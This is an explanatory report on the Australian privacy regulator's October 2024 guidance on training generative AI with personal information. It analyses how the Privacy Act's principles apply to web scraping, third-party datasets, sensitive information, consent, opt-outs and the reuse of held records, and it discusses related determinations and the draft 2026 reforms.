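# The Australian privacy regulator's October 2024 guidance on training generative AI with personal information

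## What the guidance is and the law it interprets

On 21 October 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's national regulator of privacy and freedom of information, published guidance for organisations that train generative AI models on personal information. These models learn from existing text, images or sound to produce similar material, and their training data often includes facts about real people and pictures of them. The guidance explains how the OAIC interprets the Privacy Act 1988, Australia's main federal privacy law, when a developer scrapes data from websites, obtains a dataset from someone else or reuses records it already holds. It does not create new law. On the same day, the OAIC released a companion guide for organisations that use commercially available AI products.

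The guidance defines "developer" broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models. Adapting includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. A retailer that fine-tunes a bought model on its customers' emails is therefore a developer, even if it has never built a model.

The OAIC gave public concern as a reason for issuing the guidance. Stephanie Otorepec, a director at the OAIC, wrote on the day of release that Australians had become more worried during 2024 about the use of their personal information to train AI. In September, Meta had told a Senate inquiry that it trained its AI on Australians' public posts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also just issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails and finished consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Otorepec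 wrote that existing privacy obligations already applied, and that the department itself accepted that AI-specific guardrails would not replace the Privacy Act. Developers could easily have concluded from the department's work that the rules for AI were still to come.

The guidance fitted a wider government policy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*, the government had decided after a 2023 consultation to regulate AI mainly through existing, technology-neutral laws and voluntary frameworks, and to consider mandatory rules for high-risk uses. The European Union, by contrast, had passed a comprehensive AI Act. The Australian approach depends heavily on how regulators interpret statutes that Parliament wrote with other technologies in mind.

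### The Privacy Act and whom it binds

At the centre of the Privacy Act are 13 rules on handling personal information, the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). The guidance deals with five of them:

- APP 1 requires an organisation to manage personal information openly, to publish a clear privacy policy and to have internal practices that keep it within the law.
- APP 3 limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions, requires lawful and fair means, and generally requires consent for sensitive information.
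- APP 5 requires reasonable steps to tell people about the collection of their information, in a notice separate from the privacy policy.
- APP 6 confines use and disclosure to the purpose of collection, unless the person consents or an exception applies.
- APP 10 requires reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate, up to date and complete.

None of these rules mentions AI. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out in *OAIC AI guidance regulating AI to maintain privacy* that the obligations are the same whether a person processes the information by hand or a company trains a model on it.

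The Act applies to Australian Government agencies and to organisations with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million. Most smaller businesses are exempt, but the Act covers health service providers of any size and businesses that trade in personal information, either by disclosing it for a benefit or by giving a benefit to obtain it. The trading exception may bring more AI start-ups under the Act than the turnover threshold alone would. A small company that pays a broker for a dataset about real people appears to be giving a benefit to collect personal information, and would then be covered. If it scraped similar data without paying, it might stay outside the Act, at least until it sold the data.

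The OAIC addresses the guidance to developers "who are subject to the Privacy Act", restates the A$3 million turnover threshold in the body and gives the exceptions in a note. CPO Magazine's *New OAIC AI Guidance Sharpens Privacy Act Rules, Applies to All Organizations* was therefore wrong to report the threshold as "lifted in this particular area". A regulator cannot remove a statutory exemption by publishing guidance. In iTnews' *OAIC draws lines on data usage for generative AI training*, an OAIC spokesperson described the guidelines as covering "all organisations that are using or developing AI products involving personal information". That remark is best read as describing the audience the OAIC hoped to reach. An exempt business may find the guidance useful but does not have to follow it. The exemption also looks likely to last, as the law firm Maddocks notes that the government's draft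 privacy reforms of 2026 leave it unchanged.

The Privacy Act binds any organisation of sufficient size, including a foreign one, that has an "Australian link", such as carrying on business in Australia. The Act also governs what such a company does abroad, so training a model in another country does not exempt it. To decide whether a developer carries on business in Australia, the OAIC follows a 2022 Federal Court decision on Facebook's appeal in a case brought by the Australian Information Commissioner. The test is whether the transactions that make up or support the business, or others ancillary to them, occur in Australia. The OAIC concludes that a developer whose business is providing digital platform services to Australians will generally meet this test.

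### Personal, sensitive and de-identified information

The guidance applies only when a dataset contains personal information, which means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. Names and contact details are obvious examples, but whether someone is identifiable also depends on what other information is available. A photograph that does not identify anyone on its own may do so when combined with its caption or the location stored in its metadata. The OAIC therefore tells developers to consider the data, the metadata and any labels or annotations as a whole.

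The definition of personal information covers information "whether or not it is true", so the Act can apply to information that a model has made up. The OAIC treats a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces because the words are statistically likely, as personal information when it concerns a real, identifiable person. It takes the same view of a deepfake, a realistic but false image, video or recording of someone. In May 2026 the OAIC explained in *Chapter 3 APP 3 Collection of solicited personal information* that an organisation "collects" personal information when it uses AI to generate or infer it from other information it holds. The limits on collection then apply as they would if the person had supplied the information on a form.

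Sensitive information is a protected class of personal information. It includes health and genetic information, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, biometric templates, and biometric information for use in automated verification or identification. An organisation generally needs consent to collect it. The OAIC is not wholly consistent about material that shows a sensitive fact without stating it, such as a photograph of a face. Its introductory definitions include photographs from which race or health information "can be inferred", but it later describes information as sensitive where it "clearly implies" such a matter. Many ordinary portraits would meet the first standard but not the second.

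Information is de-identified when no individual is reasonably identifiable from it in its context, and it then falls outside the definition of personal information. The OAIC treats de-identifying records as a use of them for a purpose other than the one for which the organisation collected them, so APP 6 applies to that step. A developer that gathers information about identifiable people must also meet the rules on collecting personal information, even if it plans to remove the identities before training. The OAIC cites a 2022 paper by Brown and colleagues, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, for the finding that automated filters can help to remove well-defined items such as government identifiers, but may miss private facts in the free text of a message. Otorepec adds that re-identification is becoming easier. The OAIC advises treating data as personal information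 wherever there is doubt.

### Where Australian law differs from European law

Because companies develop models for use in many countries, the OAIC tried to align its guidance with what regulators in Britain, France and Canada had published. Otorepec said this was possible, for example, on approaches to accuracy and on the kinds of information people need about a developer's practices. It was not possible everywhere, and Otorepec stressed that the Privacy Act has no "legitimate interests" basis for handling data and no business improvement exception.

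Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent is one, and legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), is another. The latter permits processing without consent when it is necessary for a legitimate interest of the organisation or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override that interest. A developer in Europe can therefore argue that building a useful model is a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to do so, and that its safeguards keep the intrusion small enough. Singapore has a narrower exception for business improvement, which in defined circumstances lets a company use personal data without consent to improve its products and services.

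An Australian developer can make neither argument. If it wants to train on information that it collected for another purpose, and the person has not consented, it will usually have to show that the person would reasonably expect that use and that the use is related to the original purpose. A benefit to the company, however large, does not satisfy this test. In its 2026 chapter, the OAIC interprets the words "reasonably necessary" in APP 3 as requiring an organisation to weigh the impact on privacy against the benefits of collection. This balancing is an additional condition on collection and does not permit anything the Act otherwise prohibits.

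### How much legal weight the guidance carries

The guidance is the regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court may disagree with it. The law firm Mallesons says that the APP Guidelines, the OAIC's general commentary on the principles, are not binding but indicate how the OAIC intends to apply the law. The AI guidance, which cites the APP Guidelines throughout, has the same practical force. A developer that departs from it does not break the law by doing so, but can expect the OAIC, which enforces the Act, to object.

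The OAIC's view that proportionality is implicit in APP 3 rests partly on an April 2026 determination about IRE Pty Ltd. The Administrative Review Tribunal is reviewing that determination. The OAIC acknowledges in a footnote that the position "is not settled" and says it will change the text if the outcome requires it.

The OAIC tries to separate legal requirements from good practice, and says it presents anything that is best practice, and not clearly required, as a recommendation or suggestion. For example, it says developers "must" collect personal information by lawful and fair means, because APP 3 requires it, but "recommends" that they seek contractual assurances from dataset suppliers, which no principle expressly requires. Much of the guidance uses "should", however, and readers have to check the Act to see whether those passages describe a legal requirement. One of them advises developers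 to assume that the Act applies in cases of doubt. A developer that ignores this advice takes a risk, but breaches the Act only if the data is personal information and the developer has mishandled it.

### Privacy by design and the matters left out

APP 1 requires reasonable steps to put in place practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance. The OAIC therefore advises "privacy by design", which means building privacy protections into a project from the planning stage. The main tool for this is the privacy impact assessment, a systematic study of how a project may affect people's privacy and how to reduce or remove the harm. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know in advance what others will use it for. The OAIC advises developers to start early with general risks, such as attacks that make a model reproduce its training data, and to revise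 the assessment as they learn more. Those who later fine-tune or deploy the model should consider the risks of their own intended use, and the OAIC suggests that the original developer give them the information they need.

The guidance covers planning and designing a model and compiling its training data. It leaves out testing and deployment, although the Act applies to both. It only briefly mentions overseas transfers (APP 8), the security and destruction of data (APP 11), and people's rights to see and correct information about themselves (APPs 12 and 13). The lack of detail on correction matters most for a trained model. Otorepec wrote that "unlearning", the removal of particular information from a model after training, did not yet appear to be a robust solution. The OAIC still expects a developer's privacy policy to explain how access and correction will work for both the dataset and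 the model, though the guidance offers no method for carrying them out.

### Changes since October 2024

In January 2026 the OAIC's page still carried its original date, and there is no sign of a revision since. The AI guidance still cites the 2019 version of the chapter on APP 3, although the OAIC's *Summary of version changes to APP guidelines* dates a new version to 13 May 2026. The new chapter is consistent with the AI guidance and in places more concrete. For example, it lists collecting personal information to train an AI model, when de-identified information or less personal information would do, as collection that may not be reasonably necessary. The OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) records new duties, from 10 December 2026, to disclose certain automated decision-making in privacy policies.

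A larger change to the law may follow. On the day the guidance appeared, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind called in the OAIC media release for a new obligation on businesses to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. On 31 August 2026 the government announced a draft bill containing such a test, in the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). According to the department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, the test would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6, and a separate rule would cover consent for sensitive information.

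The bill would also change the definition of personal information from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" a person, and make clear that whether information is de-identified can change with circumstances. The change to the definition of sensitive information could matter most to developers. The department gives the example of a company that takes an order for a halal meal. The order would not be sensitive merely because it could reveal the customer's religion, but it would become sensitive if the company recorded that inference or used it, for instance to send marketing about a religious festival. By the same reasoning, a photograph would not be sensitive merely because someone could infer the subject's race from it, which is a narrower position than the OAIC took in 2024.

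Consultation on the bill closed on 18 September 2026, and the government still had to consider the bill further. *A further stage of privacy reform*, by the law firm Thomsons, reports that the government aimed to legislate by December 2026. If Parliament passes the bill in this form, the OAIC will have to rewrite the parts of its guidance that deal with collection and reuse, because the bill removes the principles those parts interpret.

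## Collecting training data: scraping, third-party datasets and sensitive information

APP 3 governs what personal information a developer may collect to train a model. The developer must need the information, collect it by lawful and fair means and, in most cases, obtain consent before collecting sensitive information. It must also collect the information from the individual unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The developer must meet all of these requirements, so consent does not allow it to collect information it does not need.

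The requirements apply from the moment a scraper copies a page. According to the OAIC's 2026 chapter on APP 3, an organisation collects information even if it holds it for only milliseconds. The chapter relies on a February 2026 decision of the Administrative Review Tribunal about facial recognition in Bunnings hardware stores. A developer can therefore avoid collecting personal information by leaving a page out of the crawl, but not by removing names after copying it. The OAIC also treats scraped information as "solicited", because running a scraper is an active step. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that personal details it never wanted fall under APP 4, which covers unsolicited information.

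### What the model needs

The OAIC expects a developer to begin by specifying what the model is for. The purpose must be current, since a possible future product does not justify collecting data now. The developer should then consider whether it could train the model without personal information, with less of it, or with de-identified records. In the guidance's example, a model that analyses brain scans and drafts a preliminary report will probably need scans and the accompanying medical reports, but the developer should consider removing metadata or annotations that identify the patient.

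The OAIC considers collection "reasonably necessary" if a properly informed, reasonable person would agree that it is necessary, and the organisation must justify it. Information that is merely helpful, desirable or convenient does not qualify. This is awkward for developers of general-purpose language models, who usually gather more text because more text helps. They have a better case for collecting some personal information than other kinds. For example, a chatbot needs information about prime ministers to answer questions about them, but it does not need the home addresses and telephone numbers on the same pages.

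An April 2026 determination shows how strictly the regulator may apply the standard. In *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, Kind (2026) ruled against the company behind 2Apply, an online rental application form. One objection was that the company asked every applicant for emergency contacts and vehicle details, when only the successful applicant's would be needed. A web crawl similarly gathers information about everyone because some of it will prove useful, although the case involved neither scraping nor AI and the tribunal is still reviewing the determination.

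The guidance suggests several ways to collect less personal information. A developer can exclude public social media profiles and other sites that hold a lot of it, leave out whole categories of data, or limit the crawl to certain periods. The developer can also limit annotations to what training requires and filter the dataset before training begins.

### Whether to ask the individual

Scraped data never comes directly from the person it describes, so a developer has to show that direct collection would be unreasonable or impracticable. The guidance gives no example of scraping that meets this test. It refers readers to a 2022 paper by Kemp on adding outside data to customer profiles. The paper's title calls the rule "Australia's forgotten privacy principle".

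A developer that scrapes pages about millions of strangers can plausibly say that it could not have asked them all. That argument is much weaker for a small, targeted dataset. A company that needs 5,000 voice recordings to fine-tune a speech model could recruit speakers, and recruitment would not be impracticable just because scraping is cheaper.

### When scraping is unfair

Collection is unlawful if it involves, for example, hacking, trespass or disobeying a court order. The OAIC does not count a breach of contract as unlawful, so scraping a site against its terms of use does not by itself make the collection unlawful, but it may help to make it unfair.

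A fair means of collection does not involve intimidation or deception and is not unreasonably intrusive. Collecting information without the person's knowledge is generally unfair too, and the OAIC considers scraping generally covert, because developers can rarely tell people about it in any effective way. It stops short of calling all scraping unfair. That depends on the circumstances, and the guidance lists six that matter:

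- what the individual would reasonably expect
- how sensitive the information is
- the purpose of the collection, including how the model is meant to operate
- the risk of harm to individuals
- whether the person concerned intentionally made the information public, as opposed to someone else posting it
- what the developer will do to prevent privacy impacts, such as deleting or de-identifying data or giving people control over its use.

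In a hypothetical example that is not from the guidance, one developer scrapes a health minister's speech from the minister's own website. Another scrapes a photograph of a recognisable patient in a hospital bed, which a stranger visiting the ward posted on a public social media page.

| Factor | Minister's speech | Patient's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable expectation | People will copy, quote and analyse it | Nobody will use it commercially; the patient may not know it exists |
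| Sensitivity | Political opinions, stated deliberately | Health information, visible in the image |
| Purpose of the model | Answering questions about public policy | Generating realistic pictures of people |
| Risk of harm | Low, mainly misquotation | Embarrassment, exposure or discrimination |
| Who made it public | The minister | A stranger |
| Developer's safeguards | Modest ones may be enough | Removing the image is the obvious one |

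Scraping the photograph is probably unfair. Scraping the speech is probably fair, but the speech contains political opinions, which are sensitive information, so the developer generally needs consent to collect them. By publishing the speech, the minister arguably consented to people reading and quoting it, but it is less clear that this covers training a commercial model, since consent must be specific.

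In its 2026 chapter, the OAIC gives a slightly different list of factors for collection in general, adding whether the person is in a vulnerable situation and whether the design of a website or form manipulates their choices. The OAIC also says that the meaning of "fair" should change with circumstances and community values. This lets the regulator respond to new technology, but developers cannot be sure that a method acceptable this year will remain so.

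### The rulings behind the fairness test

The guidance cites two rulings on whether scraping is fair, against Clearview AI and Court Data Australia, neither of which concerned training generative AI. Clearview, an American company, ran a facial recognition service with a database of more than three billion images from social media and other public websites. Users could upload a photograph of someone to find other pictures of that person. In 2021 Angelene Falk, then the Information Commissioner, ruled that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. According to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021), Falk also found that the company had failed to notify people, ensure accuracy and put proper compliance practices in place. Falk considered the covert collection of faces unreasonably intrusive. Social media users did not expect a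 company to turn their pictures into biometric templates for an unrelated purpose, and a face cannot be replaced like a stolen password. Falk ordered Clearview to stop collecting images from individuals in Australia and to destroy those it had.

On review in May 2023, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed that the Privacy Act bound Clearview, that the company had collected sensitive information without consent and that its compliance practices were inadequate. But it did not uphold the finding that the scraping was unfair, according to the headline of Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act*, and DLA Piper's *What is data scraping?* (2025) reports that it did not uphold the finding on notice either.

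The tribunal never made final orders. According to an OAIC briefing from late 2025, Clearview's founder told a hearing in December 2022 that the company was still collecting images from websites on Australian servers. In July 2023 Clearview said that it had actually stopped crawling in October 2022, and had blocked Australian servers by the time it resumed. The tribunal ordered it to produce documents to prove this, and Clearview withdrew its application six days before they were due. The original determination therefore still stands, as the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) emphasises. In that statement Kind declined to take further action against the company, but said that such practices were becoming more common because of generative AI.

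The Clearview determination is weak authority for the view that scraping is unfair. It has legal effect, but the only tribunal to review it disagreed on that point. The AI guidance cites the determination on fairness but not the tribunal's decision. The finding that Clearview needed consent to collect biometric information is much stronger, because the tribunal reached the same conclusion.

Court Data Australia, the trading name of JFA (Aust) Pty Ltd, also collected personal information from the internet automatically. In February 2024 the OAIC found that it had breached the rules on fair collection, notice and accuracy but awarded no compensation, according to the law firm Stephens' *Compensation for privacy breaches determined by the OAIC*. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which had replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave a decision in the matter in May 2025. The OAIC now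 relies on that decision for the principle that an organisation may not use information however it likes just because it is public. The person's knowledge and reasonable expectations still matter. The decision supports the 2024 guidance more directly than Clearview does.

A month after releasing the guidance, the OAIC ruled against two property-training companies linked to Dominique Grubisa: Master Wealth Control, which traded as DG Institute, and Property Lovers. The companies encouraged clients to look for property owners who might sell cheaply because of divorce, bankruptcy or a death in the family. To find these owners, they took information from court lists and death and funeral notices and matched it with other databases, as DLA Piper describes. The companies removed some names from the resulting lists "for privacy", but still showed clients how to re-identify the people.

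According to the OAIC's *Grubisa companies interfered with Australians' privacy by scraping data*, Kind found the collection unfair partly because the people concerned did not know about it and could not reasonably have expected it. Her other reasons were that these people were in vulnerable positions, or the companies believed they were, and that the companies had ignored the terms and conditions of the websites and databases they used. She also found that the companies had failed to meet their obligations on notice, accuracy and privacy policies. Kind ordered both companies to stop the unfair collection, destroy their lists within 30 days and update their privacy policies. Property Lovers also had to publish an apology. The Act does not class bankruptcy or divorce as sensitive information, so these people's protection depended on the fairness requirement rather than on consent.

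These cases did not involve AI training either. In *Data scraping and AI*, the law firm Sparke Helmore notes that people rather than AI had compiled the data, but thinks the lessons extend to scraping with AI. The lessons apply only partly to a developer who trains a language model on court lists. The developer also collects information without the subjects' knowledge, but does not normally set out to find and approach people in distress, and this difference in purpose would count in the developer's favour under the six factors.

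### The fastproperty.ai investigation

In April 2025 the OAIC opened another investigation into Property Lovers, over fastproperty.ai, a map-based property search tool. A video had promoted the tool as a way to find "motivated sellers" from court lists and deceased estates. The product had AI features, but the investigation concerned the information shown on the map, not the training of a model. Property Lovers said the platform belonged to an independent third party. After examining three people under compulsion and issuing 13 notices for information and documents, the OAIC concluded that Property Lovers had commissioned, funded and controlled the platform.

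The OAIC nevertheless did not find the company in breach, because the data did not contain personal information. The company conceded that the map had used scraped court listings until the November 2024 determination. After that, a property research company supplied the data by searching real estate websites for about 40 phrases, such as "mortgagee in possession" and "must sell". It passed on only the address, property type, number of bedrooms, price and heading of each listing. The OAIC's *Report of Commissioner-initiated investigation into Property Lovers and fastproperty* accepts that someone could identify an owner through a land title search. But it treats a heading such as "Motivated Vendor - Must Sell!" as generic marketing about a transaction, not information about the owner.

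The OAIC closed the investigation in May 2026 and said this was not an endorsement of the company. *Australian property tech firm cleared by privacy watchdog, but concerns remain* (Maguire, 2026) reports that the regulator referred some of the conduct to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. For developers, the case shows that changing a dataset's source can take it outside the Act even when its commercial purpose stays much the same. The result might not hold under the draft bill, which would cover information that "relates to" a person. A statement that an owner must sell could well meet that definition.

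### Consent and photographs

The presence of personal information on a public website does not mean that the person it describes has consented to its use for AI training. Someone else may have posted it, and even people who post their own information may not expect a developer to collect it. A website's failure to block scrapers does not imply consent either. The OAIC says that developers should not generally infer consent from a failure to object, and the people described on a website may have no say in whether it blocks scrapers.

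The consent rule is particularly important for developers of image models. In one example in the guidance, a developer collects public profile pictures from a social media site. The developer needs consent or an exception because the pictures are clear enough for a viewer to recognise the people and infer their race or medical conditions. On this reading, the rule covers most profile pictures. A label can also make an image sensitive, for example if an annotator records that the person in it has a disability.

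The exceptions are of little use to a commercial developer. They mainly cover collection that a law requires or authorises, specified situations such as serious threats to health or safety, certain health purposes, enforcement bodies and non-profit organisations. A medical developer might rely on the exception for research relevant to public health, but would have to show that de-identified information would not serve the purpose, that obtaining consent was impracticable, and that the collection was required by law or followed approved rules or guidelines. Without consent or an exception, a developer must delete the sensitive information from the dataset.

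### Whether a web-scale dataset can comply

The duty to delete is manageable for a few thousand scans or customer records, which people can check by hand. A web crawl is too large for that, so the developer has to depend on software. Brown and colleagues found that sensitive information often appears in ordinary prose, where filters are weakest. A filter can look for a Medicare number by its format, but a blog post saying that a named neighbour has stopped going to mass contains no such pattern.

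Even a very good filter would miss many pages containing sensitive information. If, for example, a crawl contained one billion pages, one in a hundred included sensitive information about an identifiable person, and a filter detected 99% of those, the filter would still miss 100,000 pages. The obligations on notice and accuracy require only reasonable steps, but the consent rule has no such qualification, so a developer that has filtered carefully may still have collected sensitive information unlawfully.

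Developers can collect less sensitive information by excluding social media, forums and personal blogs before the crawl, but they lose much of the informal language that a chatbot needs, and will still find people's health, religion and politics in news reports. On a strict reading, probably no one could assemble a general web dataset that complied fully. The OAIC has not drawn that conclusion. It says that a developer will "generally" need to destroy sensitive information collected inadvertently, but does not say how hard the developer must look for it. A developer's best protection is probably a record of which sources it excluded, how it tested its filters and what it deleted. The deletion needs to happen before training, because removing information from a finished model is much harder.

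### Datasets compiled by someone else

These rules also apply when a developer obtains a dataset from a third party. The developer is collecting personal information from the supplier, and the supplier's conduct affects whether that collection is lawful and fair, such as whether it told people that it would pass on their information for AI training and whether it obtained consent for sensitive information on the developer's behalf. If a dataset consists of links and the developer downloads the material behind them, the OAIC treats this as scraping.

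For a licensed dataset, the OAIC recommends a contractual term stating that the supplier's collection and disclosure of the information do not breach the Privacy Act. If the Act does not cover the supplier, the term should state that they would not breach the Act if it applied. The developer should also ask where the personal information came from and request copies of what the supplier told people. These documents are more useful than the contractual term alone, because if the supplier's statement is false, the developer may be able to sue but still lacks the consent of the people in the dataset. The OAIC also warns that an organisation may be liable for what its contractor does, which would include a company hired to scrape data.

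A developer that downloads a free dataset such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, must accept fixed terms and cannot negotiate a promise of compliance with Australian law. The OAIC tells these developers to study what the publisher discloses about its sources and methods, and to assess the data as they would data they had scraped themselves. They may then have to delete sensitive information and delete or de-identify other personal information before using the dataset.

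### Notice to people the developer cannot contact

APP 5 requires developers to take reasonable steps to inform people whose personal information they collect, but a developer that scrapes the web often has no contact details for them. The OAIC accepts that individual notice may be impractical, and suggests that the developer publish and promote a general notice on its website. The notice should describe the categories of personal information used and the kinds of websites scraped, with domain names and URLs if possible. The OAIC considers it good practice to leave a reasonable interval between giving notice and starting to train, but does not specify how long.

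Such a notice has limited practical value. Most people have no reason to visit the website of a company that may have scraped an old forum post, and those who do may not realise from a list of domains that their data was collected. The notice could satisfy APP 5 if nothing better was practicable, but the OAIC's 2026 chapter warns organisations not to consider a collection fair simply because they gave notice of it. A notice is more useful if it names specific sites, appears well before training and offers a way to have information removed, because people who see it can act on it.

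## Reusing information already held, and the duty of accuracy

A developer that trains on its own records avoids the main problem with scraping, because it has usually collected the information openly and from the people concerned. But under APP 6, an organisation may use or disclose personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, unless the person consents or another exception applies. The rule also covers a business that gives its records to an outside developer, since that is a disclosure.

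### The steps of APP 6

The organisation first has to identify its primary purpose, meaning the specific function or activity for which it collected the information. According to the OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts* (2022), the context usually shows this purpose. If a customer gives an address to buy a product, the purchase is the primary purpose, even if the seller had other uses in mind. A social media company's primary purpose is likewise to provide that particular service, and AI training does not become a primary purpose because the company always planned it. APP 6 lets related companies share personal information that is not sensitive, but the recipient takes on the original primary purpose.

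If training is a secondary purpose, the organisation can ask for consent, which has four elements:

- The person is adequately informed before consenting.
- The person consents voluntarily.
- The consent is current and specific.
- The person has the capacity to understand and communicate it.

The first element is hard to meet because few people understand how training works. The OAIC suggests explaining what the model does, what types of personal information the developer will use, and how the developer will use them at each stage. Agreement to an entire privacy policy is too broad to count as consent to training. People can also withdraw consent, and the organisation then cannot rely on it for any future use. A developer must at least leave the person's records out of the next training run.

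Without consent, most developers have to rely on the reasonable expectations test. The person must reasonably expect the secondary use, and that use must be related to the primary purpose. The OAIC's *Chapter 6 APP 6 Use or disclosure of personal information* describes the first requirement as an objective test of what a properly informed, reasonable person would expect. The organisation has to justify its conclusion. People who expect a use may expect it to involve only some of their information, so the organisation should use the minimum it needs.

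Under the second requirement, the two purposes must have more than a tenuous link. For sensitive information the link must be direct, which the OAIC interprets as a close association. Its example is a health provider who cannot treat a patient and tells a colleague at the same clinic that the patient needs treatment. The OAIC says that a direct relationship will be difficult to establish when a company collects information to provide a service and then uses it to train a model that it commercialises outside the service.

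The remaining exceptions resemble those for collecting sensitive information and rarely apply to commercial training. Australian law also has no legitimate interests basis to rely on instead.

### Why the time of collection matters

The OAIC gives particular weight to what people expected when the organisation collected their information, because that is when the primary purpose is fixed. It asks whether a collection notice or privacy policy mentioned AI training at that time, and whether such training was then a well-understood internal business practice. The notice has to refer explicitly to training AI models rather than give a vague purpose such as "research".

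The OAIC says that updating a privacy policy or sending a notice will generally not be enough by itself to change what people expect for information they have already supplied, though it accepts that later notices may be relevant. If it were enough, a company could gain new rights over decades of records by editing a web page. The people who supplied those records decided what to reveal under the old terms, and many will never see the updated policy or notice.

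Under this reasoning, newer data could be treated differently, because someone who joins a service in 2026 knows much more about AI training than someone who joined in 2010. But people may know about AI training in general without expecting a particular company to train on their messages. The OAIC thinks reasonable expectations will be difficult to establish in many cases, given the possible harms and the level of public concern.

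### When information on a public website is "held"

APP 6 applies only to personal information that an organisation holds, meaning information in a record that the organisation possesses or controls. The Act's definition of a record excludes generally available publications, so a company might argue that it does not "hold" its users' public posts and can train on them freely.

The OAIC warns against relying on this argument. Drawing on its 2024 ruling about Court Data Australia, it says that a website is not a generally available publication merely because anyone can open it. It also matters what kind of information it is, how prominent the site is, how likely people are to visit it and what steps they must take to reach the information. A national newspaper's front page is much more likely to qualify than an old comment that a reader can find only by creating an account and searching for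 it.

### The three reuse examples

The guidance applies APP 6 to three hypothetical organisations.

| | Social media company | Chatbot provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | Operating the service | Providing the chatbot service | Responding to customer queries |
| New use | Training a language model to license to others | Training later versions of the model behind the chatbot | Having a developer fine-tune a model for the bank's customer chatbot |
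| What people learn | The privacy policy changes in 2024, but the posts go back to 2010 | A sentence above the input field explains the retraining, with details in the privacy policy | The bank tells current and former customers about its plan and lets them opt out |
| OAIC's view | Not permitted where the link is too tenuous and users would not have expected it | Likely to be within users' reasonable expectations | The bank takes these steps "to comply with APP 6" |

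The social media company announced the new use only after collecting the posts, so the announcement is weak evidence of what users expected when they wrote them. The company also plans to license the model, and a product for other businesses has little to do with operating the service. Since APP 6 requires the new use to be both expected and related to the original purpose, either problem would be enough to defeat the company's case. If it trained a model only to detect spam on its own platform, it would have a better argument that the use was related, but it would still have to show that users in 2010 expected it.

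The chatbot provider's case depends mainly on people seeing the explanation before they type anything. The retraining also improves the service they are using. The OAIC considers only the users' expectations, but prompts often contain information about other people. If a user asks for help with a letter to a sick brother, the brother has not seen the notice. His illness is also sensitive information, so the retraining would have to be directly related to the primary purpose. The example does not address either point.

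The bank's case is harder to explain. Like the social media company, the bank wants to use old records that customers supplied before anyone mentioned AI. Its old and new purposes are more closely related, however, because the chatbot will answer the same kinds of queries. The bank also contacts the people affected and lets them opt out. It changes its privacy policy and collection notice, and agrees with the developer on protections such as filters to keep customers' details out of the chatbot's answers. Since notice alone is generally insufficient, the opt-out appears to be the deciding factor. The OAIC does not say whether the opt-out creates consent or changes what customers reasonably expect.

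The bank and the social media company could avoid much of this difficulty by de-identifying the records. APP 6 should not prevent this, because the OAIC treats de-identification as a normal business practice related to the primary purpose, and directly related where the information is sensitive. The bank should consider this option first, although free-text queries are hard to de-identify fully.

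### What an opt-out can achieve

An opt-out lets an organisation proceed unless a person objects. The OAIC recommends offering one where a developer cannot clearly show that training is expected and related to the primary purpose, but is inconsistent about whether the developer also needs consent. It tells developers to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out in the guidance's main takeaways and practical steps, but uses "and" in the quick reference guide and closing tips. *Privacy considerations when developing or training generative AI models*, a checklist the OAIC published with the guidance, uses "and/or".

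If the correct word is "and", the opt-out is an extra protection for people whose consent the developer must seek anyway. If "or" is also correct, a developer could train on the records of everyone who stays silent. APP 6 contains no exception for people who fail to opt out, so their silence has to amount to implied consent or help show that they would reasonably expect this use.

Silence is weak evidence of consent here, as it is with scraped data, and the OAIC says that inferring consent from an opt-out is appropriate only in limited circumstances. An organisation has a better case if:

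- it presented the option clearly and prominently
- the person probably received and read the information
- it explained what would happen if the person did not opt out
- it did not bundle the option with other purposes
- opting out was easy and cost little or nothing
- the consequences of not opting out are not serious
- a person who opts out later will, as far as practicable, be in the same position as if they had done so earlier.

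Suppose the bank emails 100,000 current and former customers, 60,000 open the message, and 2,000 of those opt out. The bank has no good basis for inferring consent from the 40,000 who never opened it. It has some basis for inferring consent from the 58,000 who opened it and did nothing, if the message was clear and gave them enough time to opt out. However, some of them will have closed it without reading to the end. If a query contains sensitive information, the bank should generally seek express consent.

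The last factor on the list is particularly hard to satisfy in AI training. A customer who opts out of a mailing list stops receiving mail. If a customer opts out after training, the bank can delete the query from its dataset, but the model may already have learned from it. An opt-out period that closes before training begins avoids this problem for people who respond in time, which is one reason to make the period long.

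The OAIC's advice to the social media company blurs the distinction further. It says the company could "seek consent" by telling users about the plan, giving them an easy way to remove their posts and allowing enough time, which is in substance an opt-out. The most defensible reading is that a well-designed opt-out strengthens a developer's case and makes the OAIC less likely to object, but does not make an unlawful use lawful. A developer with an unrelated purpose still needs actual consent, express or implied.

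Read, Evans and colleagues (2025), of the law firm MinterEllison, state in *OAIC privacy guidance for AI developers* that developers "must" provide an opt-out if they can establish neither consent nor reasonable expectations. This is stricter than the guidance, which uses "should", and an opt-out would not guarantee compliance for a developer in that position. Read and colleagues are more persuasive on the practical difficulties. Consent for historical data may be impossible to obtain, and the same person's information may be in a training set, a fine-tuning set and a database the model draws on, so developers have to apply each refusal in several places. If a developer cannot reach people and no exception applies, it must leave out or de-identify their personal information.

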